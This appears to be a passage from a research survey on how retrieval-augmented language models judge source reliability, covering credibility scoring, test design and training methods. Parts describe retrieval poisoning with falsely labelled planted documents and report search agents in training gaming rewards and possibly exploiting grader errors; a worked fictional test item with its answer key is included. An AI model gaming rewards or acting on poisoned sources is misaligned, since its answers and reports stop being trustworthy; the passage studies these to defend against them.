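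A false label can put a planted document ahead of a genuine study. Suppose the planted document has a similarity of 0.80 and the study has 0.70. With honest labels, the planted document scores 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24 and the study scores 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.67. If the forger labels the document as peer-reviewed, it scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 and ranks first. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also tested planted documents with false labels and found them harder to suppress.

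An accurate label can also mislead. The CDC's vaccine page gets 0.90 because it is a government source. A newspaper article explaining what is wrong with the page gets 0.75, so it would need 1.2 times the similarity to rank equally.

Garg, Raj and Anitha (2025), in *Structured Relevance Assessment for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, grade each source from A to F, as in the Admiralty code. They convert the letter into a number and add it to the similarity:

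score = α × similarity + β × reliability, where α + β = 1

Adding similarity and grade can rank an almost irrelevant source above a relevant one because its grade is higher. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, an A is worth 1 and a D is worth 0.25. An A source with a similarity of only 0.1 scores 0.55, while a D source that addresses the question directly, with a similarity of 0.8, scores 0.53. Multiplying would avoid this, giving scores of 0.1 and 0.2, so the D source would rank higher.

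Garg and colleagues' system answers "Unknown" if the best document's score and the model's own confidence both fall below set thresholds. This is a sensible safeguard, but a mistaken A grade can lift a bad document over the threshold, and the system will then answer the question. The researchers tested the whole system on three very small models and did not isolate the effect of the letter grades.

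Neither formula handles F well. Garg and colleagues do not state what number F gets, and any number would treat a lack of information as a degree of quality. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon rank an unknown source below user-generated text, which is the same mistake as reading F as a worse grade than E. It would be better to leave out the weight for an unknown source, or to look up who runs it.

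### Trusting the majority

A system called CrEst needs no labels. It trusts documents that agree with the majority, on the theory that sound documents will tend to support one another. A simple score of this kind is a document's average agreement with the others:

credibility of a document = sum of its agreement with each other document ÷ number of other documents

Suppose the software retrieves five documents and scores each by the share of the other four that give the same answer. If three are right and two share a wrong answer, each right document matches two of the other four and scores 0.5, while each wrong one matches one and scores 0.25. If three share the wrong answer and two are right, the scores are reversed, and the software rates the wrong documents as more reliable.

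How well a majority vote works depends on the average quality of the documents. If each of five independent documents is right 65% of the time, the majority is right 76% of the time, which is better than relying on any one of them. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 32%.

The calculation assumes independence, so the software would first have to remove copies, and coordinated stories would still get through.

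### Filter the sources or let the model weigh them?

Filtering protects models that can't be relied on to use a grade. For example, phi4 ignored a note about reprints but accepted far fewer false claims once software had removed the reprints. A bad document can do a lot of harm if a model reads it. In one comparison in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, a nearly correct wrong answer cut models' success rate from 76% to 22% on problems they usually solved unaided. A filter is also easier to inspect and correct than a neural network.

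The weakness of filtering is that it applies a general grade before anyone has considered the particular question. If a filter drops the CDC's page, the model can't explain what the agency said or why researchers objected. Keeping the page and dropping the objections is worse. Either way, the model gets no evidence of the conflict, which is the main thing an analyst would learn from an A5 grade.

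A model that reads everything can judge each source for the purpose at hand, as GPT-5.5 did well when it set aside trial results from the wrong patients. But such a model can also overlook a relation it is able to recognise, or trust a document because of its description of itself.

Jin and colleagues compared the effects of a better search tool and a better reasoner, measuring the quality of the cited pages rather than the answers. A DeepSeek model without reasoning scored 70.1 with Tavily, the lowest-ranked search tool. Replacing Tavily with Gensee raised the score to 76.0, keeping Tavily but switching to the reasoning model raised it to 75.8, and making both changes raised it to 74.1. Better search and better reasoning seem to be partial substitutes, but the top three scores are too close to rank.

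The best way to divide the work between software and a model probably depends on what the software can establish from outside the text. Software can look up a trial's registration number or a website's owner, and check whether a signature is valid, more dependably than a model can infer these facts from prose. It can then remove exact copies and pass on the remaining documents with those facts attached. If its instructions explain what the facts mean, a strong model can weigh the documents, as GPT-5.5 did with trials. Stricter filtering is safer for a small model like Qwen3-4B, which ignored the same explanation. No study described here has run both approaches on the same questions and scored the final answers, so how much filtering a strong model still needs is unknown.

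## Turning source criticism into test items and scores

Researchers need test questions and an answer key to compare strict filtering with a model that weighs every document itself. The questions are fairly easy to write, but the answer key is harder because much of source criticism has no agreed right answers, and each substitute for them measures something slightly different.

### Choosing an answer key

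Testers can ask experts to grade sources and then count how often a model agrees. For *NewsBench*, a benchmark on political news, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals to write guidelines, which other specialists used to label about 2,500 items. This takes a lot of expert time, and the experts can still be wrong. Senior fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims that the specialists had marked true and an AI judge had marked false. They found that the AI judge was right or the claim was open to real doubt in 60% of these cases.

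Outlet ratings are easy to use because rating organisations have already done the work. Vykopal and colleagues had ratings for about 8,000 web domains. But Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers with Large Language Models* that rating one news source takes months, by which time the source may have changed. The ratings also describe a publisher's average, so they can't be used to check whether a model judged a particular article correctly. Because Vykopal and colleagues left unrated domains out of their calculation, an assistant could cite any number of obscure websites without lowering its score.

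How accurate a source's statements turn out to be is closer to what "reliability" is supposed to mean. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes tracking this automatically. Software would collect a person's or organisation's past statements, sort a sample into factual claims, predictions and promises, and have a language model check them against primary sources and later events. Forethought estimates that compiling one person's record would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, depending on how deep the analysis goes.

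People could game such a record by making only safe statements or by deleting failed predictions, so Forethought suggests also tracking deletions and how interesting the claims are. For controversial subjects, it suggests letting users choose which sources to trust as a standard. That might suit a consumer product, but two users could get different records for the same politician, and a test needs one answer key.

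Synthetic cases, such as the artificial worlds of Shao and colleagues, have an exact answer that a program can calculate. They take little work to produce once somebody has written the program, and they test whether a model reasons correctly from the facts it receives. But they can make a model look better than it is, because the people who run real websites don't publish their error rates or admit to copying.

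A rubric is a list of criteria for marking the reasoning in an answer, and it works even when nobody knows the right conclusion. Experts have to write the criteria, but a language model can then do the marking cheaply. However, an answer may earn marks for mentioning the right considerations even when something else determined its verdict.

### A worked test item

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can tell reprints from independent confirmation. The claim is that Varnholt, a shipping company, has dismissed its finance director. Varnholt is fictional, so the model can't have read about it in training. A news agency reports the dismissal, and three newspapers, the Courier, the Herald and the Post, reprint the agency's story. A fourth newspaper, the Gazette, sends its own reporter, who speaks to two employees and also reports the dismissal.

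The assistant gets the four newspaper articles and their publication times. The Courier credits the agency. The Herald has cut the credit and the last few paragraphs. The Post has reworded the opening but kept the agency's misspelling of the director's name, which also appears in the other two reprints. The tester adds some background:

- Rumours of this kind are true 18% of the time.
- The agency and the Gazette are each right 80% of the time, whether a rumour is true or false, and their errors are independent.
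- The Post opened last week and has no record.
- A grade of B means right 75% to 95% of the time. (NATO's definitions give no percentages.)
- The assistant may answer "cannot be judged" to any question.

| Question | Correct answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How reliable is the Gazette? | B | It is right 80% of the time |
| How reliable is the Post? | F, cannot be judged | It has no record |
| How credible is the claim? | 1, confirmed by other sources | The Gazette confirms the agency's story independently |
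| Which articles share an origin? | Courier, Herald and Post | The agency credit, shared wording and shared misspelling |
| How likely is the claim to be true? | 78% | There are two independent reports |

Each independent report multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4:

odds = (0.18 ÷ 0.82) × 4 × 4 ≈ 3.5, or 78%

A wrong probability often shows which mistake produced it. An assistant that counts all four articles as independent answers 98%. One that treats all four as a single report answers 47%, and one that starts from even odds instead of 18% answers 94%.

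An assistant could also give the correct credibility grade for the wrong reason, by treating the reprints as confirmation. The tester can check this with a second version that leaves out the Gazette's article. The claim is then unconfirmed, with a probability of 47%, so an assistant that still answers 1 has counted the reprints.

Other versions could use reworded reprints or add notes about the articles' origin, some of them false. Metales and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro ignored a false note that reports were independent but followed a note that they shared a source. A test with only one kind of note would not have shown this difference.

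Some versions should withhold the agency's record, so that "cannot be judged" is the right answer about its reliability. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends testing both when a behaviour should occur and when it shouldn't. Its example is web search, where a test that only checks for missed searches can produce an assistant that searches for almost everything. Similarly, an assistant could learn to decline every hard question if it were never penalised for declining. When the final probability can be calculated, the tester could score "cannot be judged" as an answer of 18%, because that answer leaves the reader with the starting probability.

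### Calibration and the Brier score

For most real claims, nobody knows the correct probability, only whether the claim turned out to be true. Testers can still check whether an assistant is calibrated, meaning that the claims it rates at 78% are true about 78% of the time. This check requires many answers, and calibration isn't enough by itself. If half the claims in a test are true, an assistant that always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell the true claims from the false ones.

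The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also rewards an assistant for telling true claims from false ones:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Testers average the score over many claims, and lower is better. If the Varnholt claim is false, an answer of 0.98 scores 0.96 and an answer of 0.78 scores 0.61. If the claim is true, the overconfident answer of 0.98 does better, scoring 0.0004 while the answer of 0.78 scores 0.05.

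A single outcome can therefore favour the worse reasoner. Over many items like this one, 78% of the claims would be true, and the average scores would be:

- for 0.98: 0.78 × 0.0004 + 0.22 × 0.9604 ≈ 0.21
- for 0.78: 0.78 × 0.0484 + 0.22 × 0.6084 ≈ 0.17

More generally, if the correct probability is *p* and the assistant answers *q*, the expected score is:

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The assistant cannot change *p*(1 − *p*), which comes from the uncertainty of the claim itself. The penalty (*q* − *p*)² is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so exaggerating never improves the expected score. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule, and Forethought recommends such rules for testing the calibration of AI systems.

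The absolute difference between answer and outcome is not a proper scoring rule. In the Varnholt case, an answer of 78% would be off by 0.34 on average and an answer of 100% by only 0.22, so the assistant would score best by claiming certainty.

### Why each step needs its own score

Two mistakes can cancel out. Suppose an assistant treats all four Varnholt articles as one report and also ignores the 18% starting probability. It multiplies even odds by 4 and answers 80%, which is almost exactly right. If the item had started from even odds, the same assistant would still answer 80%, but the correct answer would be 94%. The separate question about shared origins reveals the first mistake in both cases.

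An overall grade can hide differences between assistants in the same way. Wilde and colleagues gave four models about 3,100 prompts and scored their answers for sources and accuracy, among other things. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best average source score, 81.5 out of 100, but only 59% of its answers were free of false claims. GPT-5.5 scored 74.3 for sources, and 91% of its answers had no false claims. Claude's answers were longer, which left more room for error, but its rate of false claims was also about five times GPT-5.5's. Wilde and colleagues conclude that testers should score sources and accuracy separately. The accuracy figures are rough because the AI judge tended to reject true claims.

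Testers also need to separate recognising a fact from using it. Zhang and colleagues asked models which of two disagreeing sources had the better record. In a separate conversation, they measured how much swapping the two records changed the model's choice between the sources. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol identified the better record almost every time. The swap had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B's choices but completely reversed GPT-6 Sol's.

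The Varnholt questions could therefore overstate the assistant's ability if it answers them all on one form, because a question about shared origins is also a hint. For Qwen3.5-27B, just restating the relevant facts raised the effect of swapping records from 1 percentage point to about 26. A tester should also ask for the probability alone, in a new conversation, and compare the two answers.

### Labelling one criterion at a time

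Real articles don't come with exact error rates, so researchers have tried breaking a judgement about quality into simpler questions. Pratelli and colleagues collected 352 articles from 34 Italian publishers and removed the names of publishers and authors. Two communications specialists and a doctoral student labelled the articles, with two of them labelling each one, and GPT-4o answered the same questions. This produced 6,081 annotations over six criteria. Five came from the Global Disinformation Index, an organisation that rates news sites, and covered bias, sensational language, the accuracy of the headline, whether the article opened with a factual summary, and whether it negatively targeted anyone. The sixth criterion was the type of article.

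Pratelli and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A model that graded every report B2 would have a kappa of 0, no matter how often it agreed with the army officers, because chance would produce the same agreement.

GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.71 for negative targeting but only 0.21 for bias and 0.17 for sensational language. GPT-4o was stricter, finding some sensationalism in 106 of the 188 articles that the annotators considered entirely neutral in tone. When the researchers merged the four possible answers for bias and sensational language into two, such as biased or unbiased, kappa rose to 0.48 and 0.55 respectively. Part of this gain is automatic, because disagreements between neighbouring answers no longer count once those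 answers are merged.

The figures also exclude the hardest cases, because the researchers compared GPT-4o with the annotators only where the annotators agreed with each other. The annotators disagreed about bias in 79 of 340 articles. The study also left out the things a fact checker would look up first (ownership, funding and whether other outlets had covered the story), because they can't be determined from an article's text.

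An earlier paper, *Detecting Misinformation with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals and Weak Supervision* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2023), used a language model to answer 18 yes-or-no questions about each article, such as whether it cites an expert or makes sensational claims. The model could also abstain, which counted neither for nor against the article. Software then estimated how accurate the answers to each question were by comparing them with the answers to the other questions, without labels showing which articles were true, and combined the answers into a verdict. The method beat the best existing classifiers on two collections of articles, one about the Syrian war and one of pro-Kremlin disinformation. A fact-checker can also see which answers produced a verdict and remove any that seem unsound.

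The software assumes that the signals are independent of each other once one knows whether an article is misinformation. That is doubtful because some of them overlap, such as incivility and impoliteness, or sensationalism and emotional language. Counting them separately is much like counting reprints of one report as separate sources. The software also counts citing studies in an article's favour, and several historians were impressed by the studies cited on the American College of Pediatricians' website.

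### Rubrics for research assistants

Developers already use rubrics to judge how well assistants choose their sources. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes how a language model marked each answer on five criteria:

- whether its claims matched the sources
- whether the cited sources supported the claims
- whether it covered everything the user had asked for
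- whether it used primary sources over weaker secondary ones
- whether it used its search tools sensibly

Anthropic tried several judges but found that a single judge scoring everything at once was the most consistent and the closest to human judgement. Human testers still found problems that the automatic tests missed. They noticed that early versions of the system chose content farms, which mass-produce pages to rank high in search results, over lower-ranked academic papers and personal blogs. Adding advice on source quality to the prompts helped fix this.

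The blogs show why a source's type is a poor measure of its quality. Wilde and colleagues still base their source score on type, and deduct points for state-controlled media. Preferring primary sources can also fail, as it did for the historian who searched a court brief for a funder it never mentioned.

In its later guide, Anthropic suggests a separate judge for each criterion that can answer "Unknown". This is probably better for source criticism, because a judge that scores everything at once may give a well-written report higher marks for its sources, much as army officers chose the number to match the letter.

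The guide also defines a good task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Questions about copying and dates can usually meet this standard, but many questions about motive can't. For those, a rubric could allow either conclusion and give points only for considering the relevant evidence.

### Safeguards

Some of the sources in a test should be new to the model, because it may have memorised the ratings of famous ones. Invented sources are enough to test reasoning, but testing whether an assistant can investigate requires real websites that launched after the model's training, because there is nothing to look up about an invented source.

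The tester should also run items with publishers' names shown, hidden and swapped, because a familiar name can affect a grade more than the article's quality does. Swapping two names should change the reliability grades but not the answer about which articles share an origin. Forethought proposes similar "flip tests" to detect whether a model favours the company that made it. The tester should not hide names in every item, because a publisher's record is legitimate evidence.

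Some sources in the test should be reliable on one topic and unreliable on another, to catch a model that gives each source a single grade. Suppose a dock worker is right about ships 90% of the time but about politics only 50% of the time. When he reports a claim, the model should multiply its odds by 9 if it is about ships and leave them unchanged if it is about politics.

The order of the reports should vary too. Qwen3.5-27B's choices shifted by 44 percentage points when Zhang and colleagues changed only the order of the text. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) describes DeepHalluBench, a benchmark in which research agents favoured evidence they saw early or repeatedly.

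The false claims in a test need to be plausible. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that models adopt an outside error more readily when it matches a mistake they were already inclined to make, so a test with arbitrary errors may underestimate how readily models accept false claims.

The tester must also check that the assistant is given the evidence it needs. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026), an audit in which a benchmark's developers found faults in their own data, recommends confirming that the supporting passage is in the text shown to the model, not just somewhere in the original document. If software shortened the Post's article and cut the misspelled name, an assistant might be unable to connect the article to the agency. The audit also recommends reporting how many items nobody could check.

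Finally, testers should report how well human graders agree with each other alongside the model's results, because human grades are inconsistent. Wilde and colleagues do this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Judgement | Agreement between experts (alpha) | AI judge against the final expert answers (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.75 |
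| Whether a state controls the outlet | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Whether a claim is true | 0.39 | 0.69 |

The two measures use different scales, so the judge's 0.95 doesn't mean that it outperformed the experts. Readers still need the human figures to interpret the judge's. The experts often disagreed about the truth of claims, mostly because they differed on how strictly to read a claim, so the judge's F1 of 0.69 on that task may not be a weakness of the judge. Clearer guidelines can increase agreement. On a set of calibration items, revising the guidelines raised agreement about the type of source from 0.74 to 0.82.

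### Tracing real claims

The tester wrote the articles in the Varnholt item and so knows which ones share an origin. With real news, someone has to trace the origins, and Forethought's proposal for provenance tracing could help do this. Software would break documents into individual claims, follow each claim's citations back to the original evidence, estimate the probability of uncited links, and look for sources that cite one another in a circle.

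Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle but warns that errors could accumulate as models work from earlier models' results. Software that gets each link right 95% of the time will get a whole five-link chain right only about 77% of the time. People would therefore need to check a sample of the chains before using them as an answer key.

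## Training models to weigh sources

A test item with a known answer can also serve as a training target. If a tester can calculate that the Varnholt claim is 78% likely to be true, a developer can write thousands of similar items and adjust a model's weights until its answers come close to the calculated ones. Researchers have tried this. They have also tried targets that are easier to produce, such as outlet ratings, the model's own earlier answers, and checks on whether a cited page supports a claim.

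### Making a preference survive repetition

Schuster and colleagues used a model's own ranking of sources as the target. In their test with pairs of conflicting tables, they measured the ranking by comparing the probability that a model chose table A's answer with and without the sources' names:

preference for A's source = probability of A with sources named − probability of A without them

Suppose a model gives table A a probability of 50% when both tables are anonymous, and 62% when table A comes from a government office and table B from a social media user. Its preference for the office is the difference, 12 percentage points. Subtracting removes any preference for the value itself, and showing every pair in both orders cancels any preference for the table shown first.

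Besides the general order of government, newspapers and individuals, the 13 models showed preferences within each type. All favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. Most slightly favoured people with academic titles, older people and women.

The models' stated preferences did not always match their choice of facts. When the researchers asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the preference was in the same direction as in the choice of facts, and significantly stronger, in 139 of 195 comparisons, but it reversed in 38. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, for example, accepted younger people's facts more readily but rated older people as more credible. Training a model to state sensible grades may therefore leave its choice of facts unchanged.

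Repetition overturned the ranking. The researchers set a government office against social media users and presented the users' claim in three ways:

| How the users' claim appeared | Average shift towards the users |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from one user | 30 points |
| Two identical tables from two users | 34 points |
| One table naming two users | 6 points |

When two tables contained the social media claim, every model preferred it, even if both tables came from the same user. When only one table contained it, the models still preferred the government source, although two people supported the social media claim. They evidently responded more to how often the text appeared than to how many people supported it. Instructing the models to ignore simple repetition helped but usually did not restore the original ranking.

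Schuster and colleagues then tried to repair one small model, Gemma 3 4B, by training a copy of it. The original, called the teacher, stays frozen. The copy, called the student, learns to match the teacher's answers by minimising this loss:

loss = 0.2 × *D*(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when they are identical. If the teacher gives the answers probabilities *p* and the student gives them *q*, then:

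*D* = sum over the answers of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*)

The part weighted 0.2 keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The part weighted 0.8 trains the student to answer a conflict that includes a repeated table the way the teacher answered it without the repetition.

Suppose the teacher assigns the newspaper's answer a probability of 70%. The student assigns it 65% without repetition, but only 40% when the rival table appears twice. The divergences are about 0.006 and 0.184, so the loss is 0.2 × 0.006 + 0.8 × 0.184, or about 0.15. Nearly all of the loss comes from the case with the repeated table, so training mostly corrects that answer. The researchers finished with 200 more steps on the first divergence alone to preserve the original preferences.

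The student model was trained on 1,500 conflicts between newspapers and private individuals. The test used government offices and social media users, neither of which appeared in training. It also added an instruction to consider credibility, so the results reflect both the training and the instruction.

| Comparison | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for government without repetition, before and after |
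|---|---|---|
| Government against no named source | 45.9 → 9.6 points | 29.6 → 21.5 points |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 points | 3.4 → 9.1 points |

In the comparison with no named source, repetition bias fell by 79.2% and 72.5% of the preference for government remained. In the comparison with social media, repetition bias fell by 78.3%, but the preference for government, which was meant to stay the same, nearly tripled.

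In the experiment, the model had to choose between two letters without reasoning, and the facts came in tidy tables. Schuster and colleagues point out that deleting the duplicates would have worked just as well in this setting. A more serious problem is that repetition was never informative in the training examples, so a student model could also have scored well by learning to ignore all agreement, including agreement between independent sources.

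The method also preserves the teacher's ranking of sources, including its bias towards popular newspapers. This could lead a model to undervalue marginal witnesses. A prisoner's letter may be better evidence of prison conditions than the governor's official report, but a model that ranks sources by type will rank the report higher. Schuster and colleagues accept that no single ranking suits every context, that outside interests can capture institutions, and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the institutions that drown them out.

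They also hold that trust in institutions is generally good, and ranking sources by type is still a sensible default when you know nothing else about them. But a model will learn when to set that default aside only if its training includes cases in which an obscure witness had better access to the facts than a higher-ranked source.

### Teaching the difference between a copy and a witness

In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples where agreement between reports only sometimes matters. Each problem is a yes-or-no question with several reports. The prompt states whether each report contains a new observation or repeats an earlier one, and gives each source's record of correct and incorrect measurements. From this information, a program can calculate the exact answer.

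If a source has been right *c* times and wrong *w* times, its first observation multiplies the odds by:

(*c* + 1) ÷ (*w* + 1)

A source with seven correct measurements and one mistake multiplies the odds by 8/2, or 4. Adding 1 to each count stops a short perfect record from implying certainty. A source with no record multiplies the odds by 1/1, which leaves them unchanged, as an F in the Admiralty code should.

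Suppose the odds start even and this source reports that the answer is yes, which brings the probability to 80%. The effect of another report that says yes depends on where it came from:

| Next report | Multiplies the odds by | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Someone repeats the same observation | 1 | 80% |
| The same source makes a new observation | 3 | 92% |
| Another source with an equal record makes a new observation | 4 | 94% |

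A second observation from the same source counts for a little less than one from a different source, because the first source may be less reliable than its record suggests, and then both of its observations would be doubtful.

The obvious way to train a model on such problems is to show it the exact probability for each one. Huang, Liu and colleagues compared this with a fuller method that also penalises the model in three situations:

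- its answer moves when a new report only repeats old evidence
- its answer moves by the wrong amount when a report adds new evidence
- its answer depends on the order of the reports

The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on 4,000 groups of related problems. After a chain of eight repeats, the answers of the Qwen model trained on probabilities alone had shifted by an average of 1.01 in log odds, enough to move an answer from 50% to 73%. With the fuller method, the shift was 0.09, enough to move it from 50% to only 52%. The error in the model's response to new evidence fell by 41%. Phi-4-mini improved by similar amounts.

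A model could also resist repetition by ignoring every new report. To check for this, the researchers compared pairs of reports that had the same author and finding but different stated origins. When the Qwen model was trained only on the correct probabilities for individual problems, the gap between its answers for a repeat and for a new observation was about 3% of the correct size. The fuller method raised this to 78%.

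Some of the gain may come from extra training, since the fuller method used 13 versions of each problem and the simpler one used seven. The fuller method also gave slightly worse probabilities when the starting odds and track records differed from those in training.

These problems give the correct origin of every report. With that information, the strongest models may not need the training, because Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved Shao and colleagues' similar problems almost perfectly without it. The models lack a dependable way to find out who copied whom, which Huang, Liu and colleagues leave as a separate problem.

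### Teaching a model to use a grade

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Contexts Are Equal* that the models of the time made little use of a document's credibility, even when it was labelled high, medium or low. They then fine-tuned three small models on about 15,000 examples. GPT-3.5 wrote the target answers, which used the labels to explain the correct answer.

In the study's hardest news test, three quarters of the articles were fabricated and carried low grades, while the genuine ones carried high grades. With the grades shown, Mistral 7B answered 32% of the questions correctly before training and 61% after. Llama 2 7B rose from 21% to 44%, but fine-tuning it on the same questions without grades or explanations also raised it to 38%, so most of its improvement came from general practice in answering questions.

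Pan and colleagues also tried discarding the low-graded documents. This worked less well than letting the trained model read everything, because the grades were imprecise and the discarded documents sometimes contained the answer. The result suggests that weighing sources works better than strict filtering, at least for models trained to weigh them.

The training grades did not measure reliability. They came from search software's estimate of how well each document matched the question, so the models learned to obey a label, whatever it stood for. In the tests, the grade could combine several judgements:

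grade = the lower of (relevance, reduced for age) and (reliability of the source)

A "low" could therefore mean an irrelevant encyclopedia article, an old news report or a fabrication. A historian would treat these differently, since the old report might be the best evidence of what people believed at the time.

Newer models still had trouble disregarding weak sources. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), every model repeated untrustworthy information more than 35% of the time, despite an instruction to ignore dubious sources and say "I don't know". The models did much better on another task that depended on noticing differences in quality, which suggests that they copied from sources they recognised as bad.

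### Teaching a model to give a grade

A model that obeys grades still needs somebody to supply them. Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, fine-tuned a model with a billion weights to read a statement and score its reliability from 0.1 to 1. They used more than 140,000 statements from the web and calculated the target score as:

score = rating of the outlet × share of the information left in the text

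The outlet's rating combined those of Media Bias/Fact Check, Ad Fontes Media and NewsGuard. Most of the statements came from reliable outlets, so to get lower scores, the researchers used software to damage some of the text in eight ways. Replacing words with their opposites multiplied the score by 0.40, altering numbers by 0.50, inserting nonsense words by 0.70 and misspelling common words by 0.85. A statement from an outlet rated 0.9 would get 0.36 if "is" had become "is not", and about 0.77 if it only contained misspellings.

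No outlet appeared in both the training set and the test set, so the model could not score well by memorising outlets. On about 1,100 statements from unseen outlets, its average error was 0.09, compared with 0.29 for the same model before training. Its scores accounted for 78% of the variation in the targets. When the researchers grouped the scores into low, middle and high, the model placed 92% of the low statements, 85% of the middle ones and 97% of the high ones in the right group, and never confused low with high. *TRACE* also gives an overall accuracy of 84%, which must be a mistake, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of those three figures and can't be lower than all of them.

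Good results on unseen outlets are useful, but the targets reward text that looks authoritative. Software had mangled the text of many low-scoring articles in the training data, so a model could get much of its accuracy by detecting broken English. The researchers also gave every article from an outlet the same rating, so a fluent falsehood in a respected newspaper would have a target of 0.9. They acknowledge this weakness and give the BBC as an example.

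Chandra and colleagues partly answer this by also testing the model on four collections of human-checked claims. It classified 82% correctly on Snopes, 78% on PolitiFact, 75% on FEVER and 71% on LIAR. Most of these claims are ordinary sentences, so the model had learned to do more than spot damage. On FEVER, however, a rule-based scorer reached 72% using features such as readability, emotional tone and the number of names and figures, so a model may not need to know much about the evidence to do fairly well there.

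An untrained model wrote a short explanation of each score. When the researchers changed the score, for example from 0.3 to 0.8, the explanation changed to match it in 89% of cases. They take this as a sign that the explanations fit the scores, but it also means the system would justify a wrong score as readily as a right one. In a survey of 53 users, 81% reported more confidence when they saw a score with an explanation, so adding an explanation could make a bad score more harmful.

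A better test would separate a source's authority from its style. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes varying the instructions, the dates and the sources' independence while keeping the candidate answers the same. A training set could follow the same plan, with some falsehoods in sober prose and some true statements in clumsy prose, so that style no longer predicts the training target.

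### What search agents earn rewards for

In reinforcement learning for search agents (AI research assistants), the agent attempts each question several times, and training favours the attempts with above-average rewards. The simplest reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Three methods from 2026 also take sources into account, but in different ways.

In *SOAR*, by Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), "source" means either the model's memory or the text it has retrieved. For each search, the agent collects web text and separately writes down what the model remembers. It then answers the question and declares which of the two it relied on. The reward has three parts: 1 for an answer that exactly matches the correct one, a bonus for following the required format, and a bonus if the answer is consistent with the declared source.

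In a model with three billion weights, the method reduced the share of attempts with fabricated evidence to 4.1%, from 16.1% under an earlier method. Average accuracy on seven sets of questions was 41.4%, compared with 38.6% for the best competing method. But the judge that detected fabrication checked only whether the reasoning was based on the supplied text. It was instructed to ignore whether the answer was correct, so an agent that accurately repeated a hoax from a web page would pass.

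In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) reward an agent for the steps of its argument. Suppose a question asks for the birthplace of the architect of a bridge that appears in a certain film. A language model breaks the question into separate facts about the film, the bridge and the architect. The agent gets credit for a fact if its answer names the people and things involved, its cited pages support the fact, and the fact connects to the final answer through other supported facts.

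An attempt with a wrong final answer gets nothing. For a correct one, the reward is:

reward = 0.7 + 0.3 × (share of facts credited ÷ highest share in any attempt at that question)

If an agent earned credit for half of the facts and the best attempt earned credit for 80%, the agent would get 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.625, or about 0.89.

On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard search questions, the larger of the two agents scored 24.8% when trained with this reward. It scored 18.9% when trained only on whether its answers were correct, down from 20.5% before reinforcement learning. The simpler reward had taught the agent to take shortcuts, such as answering from the last few clues without checking the others.

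The study also shows how agents learn to earn credit without doing the task. When the researchers removed the requirement that facts connect to the answer, agents found people and things that fitted isolated facts but had nothing to do with the question, and the smaller agent's BrowseComp score fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. The researchers also count at most 20 cited pages, so that an agent can't earn credit by citing everything it sees.

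These precautions work against tricks that somebody has thought of. In a sample of ten attempts, the language model that does the grading agreed with human checks on 95% of the judgements about whether cited pages supported a fact. An agent in training tries many answers, so it may find the grader's mistakes in the remaining 5% and exploit them. Developers can make this harder by having people regularly check the answers that earn the highest rewards.

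Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STAMP*, deal with which searches deserve the credit. In attempts that ended in a correct answer, 83.5% of the steps had produced no evidence, but ordinary training reinforces every step equally. *STAMP* finds each cited page that supports a needed fact and traces it to the search that first turned the page up. It then adjusts the training signal for that step:

- in a successful attempt, signal × (1 + credit)
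- in a failed attempt, signal × (1 − credit)

The credit is at most 0.10, so a useful search in a failed attempt gets a smaller penalty but never a reward. Adding this credit to the simplest reward raised the score on BrowseComp from 18.9% to 20.9%, and on a Chinese version of the benchmark from 30.8% to 36.3%.

Each supported fact carries a fixed credit of 0.03, which the supporting pages share equally. If a study and two reprints support a fact, each gets 0.01. This improves on counting citations because an agent earns no more credit for a fact by citing extra copies, but it gives the original no more credit than a reprint.

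| Method | What it rewards | Which sources can earn the reward |
|---|---|---|
| *SOAR* | Correct answer, valid format, consistency with the declared source | The model's memory or any retrieved text |
| *Chaining the Evidence* | Correct answer, plus connected facts with support from citations | Any cited page that supports the fact |
| *STAMP* | An existing reward, with more weight on searches that found support | Any cited page that supports the fact |

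None of the three training methods rewards source quality separately from faithful citation. An agent would earn as much for citing a content farm that copied a fact from an official register as for citing the register itself. Rewarding correct answers does favor good sources indirectly when sources disagree, since bad sources then lead to wrong answers. But these agents trained mostly on settled facts from Wikipedia and similar databases, and on such facts a poor page is often as accurate as a good one.

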